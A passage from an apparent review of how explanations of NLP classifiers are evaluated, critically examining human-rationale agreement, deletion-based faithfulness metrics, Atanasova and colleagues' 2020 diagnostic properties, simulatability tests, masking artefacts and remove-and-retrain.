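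People disagree more on subjective tasks. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied hate-speech detection. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.49 for the English rationales and 0.62 for the Portuguese ones. Researchers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, which can erase a coherent minority view. In one English example, two annotators labelled a post about immigration as hate speech, while the third labelled it merely offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". A majority vote on each word gives the first annotator's rationale, which leaves out "idiot". A model trained on majority markings highlighted the same words, so it matches this reference perfectly, but its IOU with the third annotator's rationale is 0.56.

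Muscato and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement by weighting each word by how many people marked it. This seems better than pretending there was a consensus, but it needs several annotators for every text, and few datasets have them.

### Human rationales under the deletion metrics

Human rationales should score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency if they are a reliable guide to what models use. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, and found that the rationales did not necessarily score well on either measure. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, average comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest (a classifier that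 combines many decision trees), so the more accurate model was not closer to the annotators on this measure.

Individual cases show several reasons for a poor score:

- In a FEVER example, the annotator marked an album's release date but left out its title. RoBERTa lost almost all its confidence when it received only the marked words.
- In an abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another. Removing the marked insult lowered the probability by only 0.001.
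- In an e-SNLI pair, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which is good evidence of a contradiction. The model had apparently not learned that the two words conflict, and the probability fell by 0.998 when it saw them alone.

The annotator is at fault in the first two cases and the model in the third, but the score alone doesn't show which case applies. A good score can also be meaningless. Annotators marked nothing in comments without a personal attack, and these empty rationales looked highly sufficient because the model predicted "no attack" for an empty input anyway.

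Carton and colleagues also tested whether the marked words were good evidence for the task, regardless of their effect on the model's confidence. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa classified the human rationales more accurately than the full texts, though in some cases only after training on rationales. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, switching from full texts to rationales lowered the probability of the original prediction by an average of 0.15 but raised accuracy. A rationale can therefore support the correct answer without reproducing the model's behavior on the full text. Carton and colleagues concluded that human rationales should not simply be treated as a gold standard. Their results are as much a problem for the deletion metrics, because a conflict between the metrics and human rationales doesn't show which is wrong.

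Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, returned to the problem with six datasets and four models of 110 to 160 million parameters. They expected models to classify texts with good sufficiency scores correctly. In most cases where they found a clear relation, texts with better scores were more likely to be misclassified. They argue that sufficiency reflects the effect of the unmarked words more than the strength of the marked ones, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". But part of the result may be arithmetic, because they tracked the probability of the correct label, which is already low when the model is wrong and so has little room to fall.

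They also compared two ways of combining several annotators' markings of hate speech. For all four models, rationales containing every word that any annotator marked had better sufficiency than rationales containing only the words that all of them marked. This is weak support for keeping disputed words, because a longer rationale leaves fewer words out.

### Understandable or faithful

The argument for measuring agreement anyway is that explanations are for people. Atanasova and colleagues accepted that high agreement does not mean the scores explain the model's prediction. They assumed that explanations closer to human reasoning would be easier for users to understand. This assumption is reasonable, but they didn't test it on users.

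One argument against using marked words as a reference is that agreement is calculated from the explanation and the markings, without using the model's behaviour. This can mislead, as with ERASER's film reviews, where attention agreed with people much better than LIME did (an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), even though LIME had higher comprehensiveness. Attention had higher agreement than LIME on five of the seven datasets, or three if the two suspicious AUPRC values are excluded. LIME had both higher agreement and higher comprehensiveness on e-SNLI and FEVER.

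Later comparisons are just as mixed. Muscato and colleagues trained hate-speech models on human markings in two ways and used attention as the explanation. On the English data, the method that aligned attention directly with the markings had a much higher IOU F1 (0.539 against 0.141) and better sufficiency, but lower comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.479). On the Portuguese data, it did better on all three measures. The two methods produce different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, and a model trained to attend to marked words has a built-in advantage on agreement. *LExT* (2025), which scored written medical explanations, found that some language models scored high on both plausibility and faithfulness and others scored low on both. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations in *Unifying VXAI* and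 say that plausibility and faithfulness do not necessarily correlate.

Agreement seems to be a useful measure of plausibility but an unsafe substitute for faithfulness. Low agreement is particularly hard to interpret because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, someone who sees an unexpected explanation can't tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty. High agreement is risky too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

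The words people mark may not be a faithful record of their reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. An annotator who marks "superb" is justifying the label "positive" and may have reached that label in some other way.

### Asking people to predict the model

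Simulatability tests involve people without asking them which words matter. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version called counterfactual simulatability, in which people read an explanation and then try to predict how the model will behave on altered versions of the original input.

In the running example, a tester could ask whether deleting "but" or "finish" would lower the probability of "positive" more. Someone who had seen A's scores would say "finish", and someone who had seen B's would say "but". The model gives 0.60 without "but" and 0.85 without "finish", so B's reader is right. B therefore does better on simulatability here, even though A agrees perfectly with the annotator. A test made only of such deletions would be close to the CORR metric, except that a person would use the scores to make predictions, so the altered inputs need more variety. *The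 Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists simulation generality, which measures this variety, and simulation precision, which measures how well people's predictions match the model's outputs. It reports that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, often misled people about how the model would behave.

Unlike agreement with marked words, this test can expose a plausible explanation that misleads readers. But readers can often guess a sentiment label from the text alone, so the tester also needs a control group that sees no explanation, and should credit the explanation only with the improvement over that group. The result also depends on how well participants read heatmaps, and each new technique requires new participants or at least a new round of questions.

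## What did the 2020 diagnostic study measure and find?

An explanation can agree with people but fail a deletion test, or the reverse, so one score is a poor guide to the others. In 2020 Atanasova and colleagues therefore scored the same explanations on five diagnostic properties, which are measurable qualities that a good explanation technique should have. They criticized earlier studies for varying at most two of three factors (the kind of technique, the task and the kind of model), which tied the conclusions to a particular set-up.

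The study used three tasks for which people had marked the important words: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. For each task, it trained a CNN (a network that looks for patterns in short runs of words), an LSTM and BERT. BERT was the most accurate, with F1 scores of 0.89, 0.86 and 0.78. The LSTM scored only 0.57 on film reviews, where random guessing would give about 0.5, so it had learned little that an explanation could reveal.

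The researchers trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights and averaged the results. They also kept five untrained copies as examples of models that process a text very differently. They evaluated Saliency, InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation, each in a mean and an L2 version, plus Occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME, and used random scores as the baseline.

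The first property is agreement with human rationales, measured by mean average precision (MAP). With BERT, the L2 version of InputXGradient agreed best with people, scoring 0.624 on e-SNLI against 0.297 for random scores, and 0.774 against 0.573 on tweets. The CNN reached a MAP of 0.816 on tweets, higher than BERT's 0.774, although Atanasova and colleagues wrote that agreement was always lower for the CNN and the LSTM than for BERT. The other four properties don't require human rationales.

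### Confidence Indication

Confidence Indication measures how well the explanation predicts the model's confidence. When a model is confident in one class, some words should have high scores for that class and low or negative scores for the others, and this gap should disappear when its confidence is low.

The tester computes saliency scores for every class, not just the predicted one. With two classes, the saliency distance is

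SD = sum over all words of (score for the predicted class − score for the other class)

With more classes, the largest, smallest and average differences take the place of the single difference. A logistic regression, a simple model that turns numbers into a probability, is fitted to part of the data to predict confidence from SD. The tester then applies it to the remaining texts and works out the mean absolute error:

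MAE = average of |actual confidence − predicted confidence|

In the running example, Explanation A's scores for "positive" add up to 0.9. Suppose its scores for "negative" add up to −0.7, so SD is 1.6. The model's actual confidence was 0.90, so if the regression converts 1.6 into a confidence of 0.84, the error is 0.06. Lower errors are better.

Shapley sampling and LIME did best with BERT. On tweets their errors were 0.073 and 0.084, against 0.092 for random scores. The gaps are small because BERT is nearly always confident, so a regression that always predicts the average confidence is usually close. Atanasova and colleagues repeated the test after adding extra copies of the low-confidence examples to the regression's training data. On e-SNLI the error was then 0.158 for Shapley sampling and 0.276 for random scores, and all the gradient techniques fell between 0.24 and 0.27.

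The researchers expected good results from the perturbation techniques, which measure changes in the model's confidence. Shapley values have a mathematically guaranteed advantage, because the values for a class always add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for a blank one. SD adds up the same values, so with two classes it practically gives the model's confidence.

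L2 gradients have the opposite problem. With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradients therefore differ only in sign, which the L2 norm removes, leaving an SD of zero for every text. Gradients taken before the conversion to probabilities may also differ in size, but the results fit the argument. For the CNN on film reviews, all three L2 versions had an error of 0.130, the same as random scores, while the mean version of InputXGradient had the lowest error of all, 0.071. The L2 norm helps on most of the other properties, so a technique's overall standing depends partly on how many properties favour signed scores.

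### Faithfulness

For Faithfulness, the tester replaces the highest-scoring 10% of words with a mask token and measures the model's performance on the whole dataset. The tester then masks 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, which avoids having to defend any one cut-off. The printed formula is, in slightly simplified notation,

AUC-TP = area under the curve of P(0) − P(i), for i = 0, 10, 20, …, 100

where P(i) is the model's F1 score with i percent of the words masked. P(0) − P(i) is a fall in performance, so a larger area should mean a better explanation. But the caption to the results states that lower values are better, and the text treats them that way.

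The values match the caption. They must be areas under the curve of remaining performance, P(i), so a low value means that performance collapsed early. Occlusion scored 69.00 with BERT on film reviews. If that were the area under a curve of performance losses, F1 would have fallen by 0.69 on average from a starting point of 0.856. That would leave an average of about 0.17, well below the 0.333 that even the untrained BERT networks scored on this task.

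The areas for e-SNLI can be compared with two rough reference values. BERT scores 0.892 with no words masked. If its score falls to that of an untrained network (0.167) once every word is masked, a straight-line decline gives an area of 53. If it drops to 0.167 after only the first 10% of words are masked, the area is about 20.

| Scores used to rank the words (BERT) | Can be negative? | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
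|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient, L2 | no | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Saliency, mean | no | 37.98 | 49.32 | 39.20 |
| Saliency, L2 | no | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 | no | 38.01 | 49.47 | 39.26 |
| LIME | yes | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | yes | 53.43 | 67.68 | 57.56 |
| Occlusion | yes | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Shapley sampling | yes | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
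| InputXGradient, mean | yes | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Random | no | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

The best gradient techniques are far ahead of random scores on e-SNLI and tweets, but about level with them on film reviews. The best value there, 49.05, varied by about 9 points between the five copies of BERT, so its lead of 0.21 over random scores is not meaningful. Length may be part of the reason, because the reviews average 835 tokens and this BERT accepts 512, so it presumably never received the end of many reviews.

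Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient techniques are the most faithful, but the table divides more cleanly by sign than by type of technique. The four versions that cannot give negative scores beat all five that can, and two of those five are gradient techniques. The same is true of the CNN and the LSTM on all three tasks. (This assumes that Saliency takes absolute values, as in its original form.)

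In BERT, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency use the same gradients because the model has no rectifier units for Guided Backpropagation to modify. Their L2 versions both scored 38.01 on e-SNLI, with a MAP of 0.615. With the mean, Saliency stayed at 37.98, while Guided Backpropagation, which keeps the signs, rose to 53.43 and its MAP fell to 0.340. This suggests that the damage came from positive and negative values cancelling out, rather than from averaging itself.

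Cancellation can't explain the poor results of LIME, Occlusion and Shapley sampling, because these methods produce one number per word from the start. In principle, signed scores should have an advantage, since masking the words that support a label while leaving those that oppose it should hurt performance most. Yet with the CNN on tweets, LIME did worse than random scores, with 65.78 against 56.45 (lower is better). Something in the test seems to have put signed scores at a disadvantage, but the results don't show what it was.

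The random baseline is also questionable. Atanasova and colleagues gave one random value per dataset for Faithfulness and for Confidence Indication, although both measures depend on the network. Their random value for e-SNLI (56.05 ± 0.71) has the same mean and standard deviation as BERT's result for Shapley sampling, which may be a copying error. The gap between L2 gradients (about 37) and LIME (about 48) doesn't depend on that baseline.

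F1 also differs from ERASER's measures because it compares the model's answers with the correct labels. Suppose a model has wrongly labelled a review because of one misleading word. An explanation that ranks this word first is right about the model, but masking that word may correct the answer and raise F1, which makes the explanation look worse. Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against using correct labels for this reason. Masking is also a problem because texts full of mask tokens are unlike anything the model was trained on.

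### Rationale Consistency and Dataset Consistency

The last two properties compare explanations with what happens inside the network. If two networks process a text in similar ways, their explanations should be similar too. Two networks can reach the same label in different ways, so Atanasova and colleagues measured how similarly they process a text by comparing their activations, the values that a network's units take when it receives the text.

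For Rationale Consistency, the tester takes two networks s and p with the same architecture, trained or untrained, and compares them on the same text x:

activation difference = |activations of s on x − activations of p on x|

saliency difference = |saliency scores from s on x − saliency scores from p on x|

The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two differences over many such comparisons. Suppose three comparisons have activation differences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. A technique with saliency differences of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60 scores 1. A technique with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.25 scores −0.5, because its explanations differ most where the networks are most alike.

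With BERT on e-SNLI, LIME came first with 0.519, followed by the mean version of Saliency with 0.356. On tweets, Saliency led with 0.294 and LIME got 0.110. The correlations were much higher for the CNN, up to 0.819 on e-SNLI. Atanasova and colleagues wrote that Occlusion was best for the LSTM on every task, and suggested that recurrent networks may suit simple perturbation techniques. Their figures support the first claim only for film reviews. LIME was slightly ahead of Occlusion on e-SNLI (0.700 against 0.697), and Saliency was well ahead of it on tweets (0.667 against 0.454).

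The random baseline should be near zero, and usually was. But for the CNN on film reviews, random scores got a correlation of 0.426, higher than the mean versions of InputXGradient (0.331) and Guided Backpropagation (0.373). Random scores contain no information about the network, yet the p-value for this correlation was about 10⁻¹⁰⁶, so chance variation in sampling does not explain it.

Text length may be the cause. If the tester adds up the differences over all the words, a long review would tend to have a large activation difference and a large difference between any two sets of scores, even random ones. The effect would be weaker for BERT, because its input limit makes many reviews the same length, and for the LSTM, because the study used only its output activations. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the correlations for random scores, which were −0.035 on BERT and 0.002 on the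 LSTM. Whatever the cause, Saliency's correlation of 0.46 on the CNN is only slightly higher than the 0.43 for random scores.

Untrained networks are another problem because they probably differ greatly from trained ones in both activations and saliency scores. Including pairs of one trained and one untrained network can therefore produce a good correlation for any technique that responds to training at all, even if it misses the finer, more interesting differences between two trained networks.

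Dataset Consistency applies the same calculation to two texts and a single network. Comparing every pair of texts would take too long, so Atanasova and colleagues used the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and another 2,000 drawn from the rest. It is less obvious what this property measures. Subtracting one text's saliency scores from another's makes sense if the texts are nearly identical, but the third word of one review has no particular connection with the third word of an unrelated review.

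The results are erratic. With BERT on e-SNLI, several gradient techniques scored about 0.40, compared with 0.047 for random scores. One of them was the mean version of Guided Backpropagation, whose agreement with people was barely above chance. On film reviews, only LIME (0.236) beat random scores (0.127). For the CNN on film reviews, Saliency scored 0.431 and Shapley sampling −0.428. Taken literally, the negative score would mean that Shapley explanations become more alike as the network's processing becomes more different, but it seems more likely to be an artefact of length or scaling.

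### Are gradient techniques really the best?

Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient-based explanations were best for all three kinds of network and all three tasks. Their main evidence is each technique's average score across all the measures, with each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A gradient technique always came first or second on this average.

The study's detailed results show how it calculated its averages. For BERT on film reviews, all ten published averages can be reproduced by rescaling each measure so that the worst score is 0 and the best is 1, and counting computing time as a sixth measure. This also requires using the version of Confidence Indication with extra low-confidence examples and dropping the minus sign from one Dataset Consistency value.

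| Rescaled score (BERT, film reviews) | Random | Occlusion | Shapley sampling | Saliency, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Confidence Indication | 0.49 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Faithfulness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Rationale Consistency | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Dataset Consistency | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Computing time | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
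| Published average | 0.517 | 0.323 | 0.481 | 0.687 |

The average is not a good measure of explanation quality, because random scores get a higher average than four of the nine real techniques: Occlusion (by a wide margin), Shapley sampling, and the mean versions of InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation. Random scores get full marks for speed because producing them takes almost no computation, and 0.99 for Faithfulness because nothing did noticeably better than chance on that test.

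Speed matters to anyone choosing a technique, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is right. When speed is excluded, random scores fall to 0.42 and Shapley sampling rises to 0.58. Saliency stays ahead, but its lead over Shapley sampling shrinks from 0.21 to 0.05. Occlusion falls to 0.19, still far below random scores.

Rescaling also hides how large the differences are. The techniques' errors on Confidence Indication ranged only from 0.120 to 0.198 in this setting, but that range counts as much as a range of 20 points on Faithfulness. The averages also can't be compared between networks, because each setting has its own best and worst scores. Atanasova and colleagues still compared them, and suggested from the CNN's higher averages that explanation techniques may work less well on large, complex networks like BERT.

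LIME had the best average in two of the nine settings. One was BERT on e-SNLI, where it scored 0.809 and the L2 version of InputXGradient scored 0.796. So even by the study's own measure, gradients were not best for every network and task. The results better support the narrower claim that, for these networks, L2 gradients agreed well with human judgments, did well when words were masked on e-SNLI and tweets, and took far less time than Shapley sampling.

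### Why LIME and gradients changed places

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues had found the opposite on e-SNLI, where LIME beat gradients in comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with people. The agreement scores were 0.513 for LIME and 0.416 for gradients. In the 2020 study, MAP was 0.465 for LIME and 0.615 for Saliency, and Saliency also had the better Faithfulness score. Both studies used BERT and data from the same collection.

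In its deletion test, ERASER removed tokens, stopped at 50% and gave most weight to small deletions, while the 2020 study masked tokens and spread its cut-offs evenly up to 100%. ERASER tracked the probability of the predicted class, and the 2020 study tracked F1, which changes only when a label changes. LIME is fitted to probabilities, so ERASER's measure suits it better. But the order also changed for agreement with people, which involves no deletion, so at least part of the cause must be the saliency scores themselves.

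The apparent reversal between the two studies most likely comes from how each reduced gradients to one number per word. On BERT, the mean version of Guided Backpropagation effectively averages the plain gradient, keeping its signs. In the 2020 study, it did worse than LIME on both MAP (0.340 against 0.465) and Faithfulness (53.43 against 48.14, where lower is better). If DeYoung and colleagues also averaged their gradients this way, the two studies agree, and the reversal appears only because two different techniques share a name.

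The networks also differed. ERASER's BERT had an LSTM and an attention layer on top, and DeYoung and colleagues appear to have trained only its top two layers. The 2020 study used BERT with a single linear layer on top. Adding an LSTM could make gradients less informative, since L2 gradients did much worse on an LSTM than on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' test with planted words.

LIME also seems to have used very few altered copies of each e-SNLI text in the 2020 study, which may have made its scores there unreliable. For BERT on e-SNLI, it took about four times as much computation as a gradient and less than half as much as Occlusion, which needs only one run for each word. On tweets, which are shorter, it took more than 500 times as much as a gradient, and its Faithfulness score of 42.17 was much closer to the gradients' 37 to 39 than on e-SNLI. However, LIME scored best on Rationale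 Consistency on e-SNLI, which would be surprising if its scores were mostly noise.

The two studies may also have explained different labels. The 2020 study measured agreement using scores for the correct label, whereas ERASER's faithfulness measures use the label the model predicted. These labels differ only where BERT was wrong, on roughly one e-SNLI pair in ten, so this can't account for a gap of this size. Testing the other causes would require changing them one at a time, starting with the mean and the L2 norm on ERASER's own network.

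### Diagnostic properties as training signals

Developers can use the properties of a good explanation to train a model. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), describes a model that answers a question or checks a claim and also selects the sentences that explain its answer. In an example from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model selects every sentence it gives a confidence of at least 0.5. Three properties provide extra signals during training: Faithfulness, Confidence Indication and a form of Dataset Consistency that she calls Data Consistency.

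For the Faithfulness signal, the training procedure masks the sentences that the model did not select, which resembles a sufficiency test. A later training step masks random words. Rationale Consistency is not one of the signals, perhaps because it would require training several networks side by side.

Training of this kind changes the explanations and possibly the model, whereas the 2020 study only scored explanations of finished models. A good Faithfulness score is weaker evidence of a good explanation when the model was trained to achieve it, because the model may have learned to handle masked text without its selected sentences explaining its answer any better. Another test is needed to tell whether the explanations improved.

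### Pairs of words and phrases

Copenhagen researchers Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein later extended the approach to explanations that score relations between words. Their paper, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), compared three types of explanation for tasks with a two-part input. For the sentences "A man sits on a bench" and "A man is standing", a word explanation might highlight "standing", a word-pair explanation might link "sits" with "standing", and a phrase-pair explanation might link "sits on a bench" with "is standing". The last two types can show that the model compared one part of the input with the other, which separate word scores can't.

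The top results of the three types contain different numbers of words (one, two and six in this example), so comparing them directly would be unfair. Sun and colleagues therefore counted the distinct words in the top phrase pairs and added words or pairs from the other types until each reached the same number.

They kept Faithfulness and agreement with people, dropped Confidence Indication and the two consistency properties, and added simulatability and complexity. The experiments used two datasets, SNLI (on which e-SNLI is built) and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They also used base-sized versions of two models, BERT and BART, a Transformer with a separate part for producing text. Each type of explanation had three versions, based on Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, so there were 12 settings for comparing the three types.

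Faithfulness consists of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but these now count changed labels instead of measuring changes in probability. Comprehensiveness is the share of tests in which masking the explanation changes the predicted label, averaged over several cut-offs. The printed formula for sufficiency adds a point when the explanation alone preserves the label, so higher would be better. But lower is better according to the captions to the detailed results, which matches the appendix's definition of sufficiency as an average of prediction changes.

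Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 settings and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs were never best, probably because phrases include words the model doesn't need, such as "on" and "a". Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven settings and single words in three. But neither word pairs nor phrase pairs clearly beat random selections on FEVER, so ranking first there means little.

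Sun and colleagues reported that pairs of either kind agreed with human annotations better than single words did. The gap was large for BART on SNLI, where integrated gradients scored 86.06 with word pairs and 70.44 with single words. For BERT on the same data, all nine explanations scored between 70.7 and 79.6, and the three random baselines scored between 75.0 and 77.0. Matching the number of words makes the comparison fairer, but it also gives random selections a high score, because six words out of a short sentence pair will often include the words the annotators marked.

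For simulatability they replaced people with a second network of the same architecture, which learns to predict the first network's answers:

gain = F1 of the simulator with explanations − F1 of a simulator without them

Both simulators receive the full text. The explanations appear as symbols around the important words, with numbers showing their rank. Sun and colleagues count phrase pairs as the most helpful in nine of 12 settings, with a gain of up to 7.9 points. In the setting with the 7.9-point gain, single words gave a gain of 8.3 points.

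The result also depends on how the simulator receives the explanation. With BERT, phrase pairs were best in five of six settings when symbols marked the words, but in only two when the same explanations appeared as a list after the text. With BART, phrase pairs were best in all six settings using the list. The test therefore partly measures how easily a particular network can use a particular format. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic simulators correlated well with people, but what works best for BERT would not necessarily work best for a person looking at highlighted phrases.

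Complexity measures how evenly an explanation spreads its scores, on the assumption that people find a few dominant words easier to understand than many equal ones. The tester divides the absolute value of each score by the total, so that the shares p add up to 1, and computes the entropy:

complexity = −(sum of p × ln p)

Complexity is 0 if one word has all the credit and ln 6, about 1.79, if six words share it equally. Explanation A, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, has a complexity of 0.94. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, single words and phrase pairs generally had similar complexity, and word pairs had more.

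Explanation B also has a complexity of 0.94, because it contains the same three numbers and the measure ignores which words they are attached to. Unlike the other three properties, complexity uses neither the model's behaviour nor anyone's judgement of the text, so a technique can improve its complexity score by exaggerating the differences between the scores it gives to words. Sun and colleagues still counted it among the four properties on which they judged phrase pairs the strongest type overall. In a 2026 thesis that includes the study as a chapter, Sun argues that no single metric is sufficient for every task and application.

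## Does removing words test the explanation or damage the input?

Every deletion score depends on how a model responds to texts that nobody would write. To score Explanation A, the tester feeds the model "slow start but a", and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The model may have relied on the deleted words, "superb" and "finish", but it may also behave erratically when a sentence stops halfway. Such a fragment is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the texts in the model's training data.

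*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the damage can be for images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value reduced a photograph classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. The surviving pixels therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the original classifier had failed mainly because it had never learned to use such pictures. Neighbouring pixels repeat each other more than neighbouring words do, so the effect in text may be smaller.

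### Confidence in meaningless remnants

Removing words can damage an input without lowering the model's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", one of their models answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As a rationale, "did" would have a sufficiency of −0.13, where lower is better.

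Such short remnants were typical. On average, 2.3 words remained of each reading-comprehension question, and 1.5 words of the second sentence in SNLI pairs. People who saw only the remnants had an F1 of 31.7 on the reading questions, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full text. On SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, accuracy was 27.7% with the remnants and 76.4% with the full text, but on neutral pairs it barely differed (52.7% and 55.4%).

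Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about a meaningless input. But a remnant that means nothing to a person can still be evidence for a model. Their paper acknowledges that SNLI contains accidental clues that let a model predict the label without the first sentence. When they gave reduced SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it predicted the same label 81.3% of the time. Quirks of one network would not easily explain that agreement. Some of the remnants probably contained clues that both networks had learned, in which case a good sufficiency score would be correct even though the rationale looks absurd.

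The experiments also cast doubt on measures that delete words in a fixed order, such as DFFOT, because a ranking computed on the full text may no longer apply after some words are deleted. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important after one more word was deleted.

To address this, Feng and colleagues continued training their models with the added goal of being as uncertain as possible about the remnants. The Tesla question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The average remnant of a reading question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions. People's F1 on the remnants rose to 51.6, so the problem was only partly fixed. The remnants did not get longer when the models were trained on randomly shortened inputs instead.

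### What people expect a score to mean

The usual objection to deletion is that when the output changes, a tester can't tell whether the model lost information or reacted to an unfamiliar kind of input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) considered this objection too weak in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argued that if a finished model's output changes when a tester replaces some words, the replacement is clearly the cause. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is asking about a differently trained model.

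Hase and colleagues' own objection concerns how people interpret the scores. People expect a heat-map to show which words the model learned from its data to treat as evidence. If the test inputs are unlike that data, the model's output also depends on its random starting weights and on settings the developer chose. The researchers call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

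They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask token. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the model's output for one is largely accidental. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different starting weights, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.80. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 for the first copy and 0.15 for the second, although both learned the same thing about "superb".

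This argument is convincing for anyone who wants to know what a model has learned. It is less convincing for an auditor who wants to know how a finished system reacts to incomplete text, because the starting weights and the developer's settings are part of what the auditor is testing.

### Deletion, masks and replacement words

A tester can choose a way of removing words (a perturbation operator) that disturbs the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five operators on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten copies of each for SNLI and ten for SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. They removed the same random words with each operator, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the strangeness of the remaining input.

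| Operator | What happens to a removed word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A mask token takes its place | Among the best two |
| Attention mask | The other words can no longer attend to it | Among the best two |
| Deletion | The text closes up around the gap | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its embedding | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
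| Replacement words | A language model fills the gap, and the tester averages over many fillings | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The poor result for replacement words is surprising, because filled-in text should look the most natural. But accuracy may be a misleading measure of strangeness here, since replacement words can add evidence for another label without damaging the text. For example, "Slow start but a dreadful finish" reads normally, and negative is a reasonable label for it.

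The best operator for one model can be the worst for another. Masks suit BERT because it was originally trained largely to guess masked words, but models that produce text one token at a time have no such training. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared attention explanations of GPT-2, an early model of this kind, with random sets of words. The explanations did better than the random sets 59.8% of the time with the other words deleted, but only 12.9% with them replaced by an "unknown word" token.

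### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the pixels that an explanation technique ranks highest in every training and test picture. It then trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. A better technique should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

One experiment used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried any information about the label, and a ranking that put the inputs in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly even though the inputs being removed were useless. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone. On real photographs, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only two techniques, both of which combine the results from 15 noisy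 copies of each picture, did clearly better.

ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose many reviews contain both "superb" and "magnificent", and the original model relied only on "superb". A correct explanation leads the tester to remove "superb", but the retrained model learns to use "magnificent" and accuracy stays high, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognised this redundancy and hoped to detect it by removing more and more of the input until accuracy suddenly dropped.

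Andreas Madsen and colleagues developed a recursive version for text, which recomputes the saliency scores after each round of retraining and then masks more words. In the example, "magnificent" would get a high score from the retrained model and be masked next. This deals with redundancy, but after the first round the scores no longer explain the original model. Both versions need many training runs, and they evaluate a technique over a whole dataset, so a user can't use them to check whether a particular explanation is good.

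*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found a more basic fault in ROAR. Low accuracy after retraining shows that the removed pixels contained information about the label, but not that the explanation contained information about the model. If the label always equals the first of two random bits, a rule that always removes the first bit gets the best possible ROAR score, even though the rule does not depend on the model.

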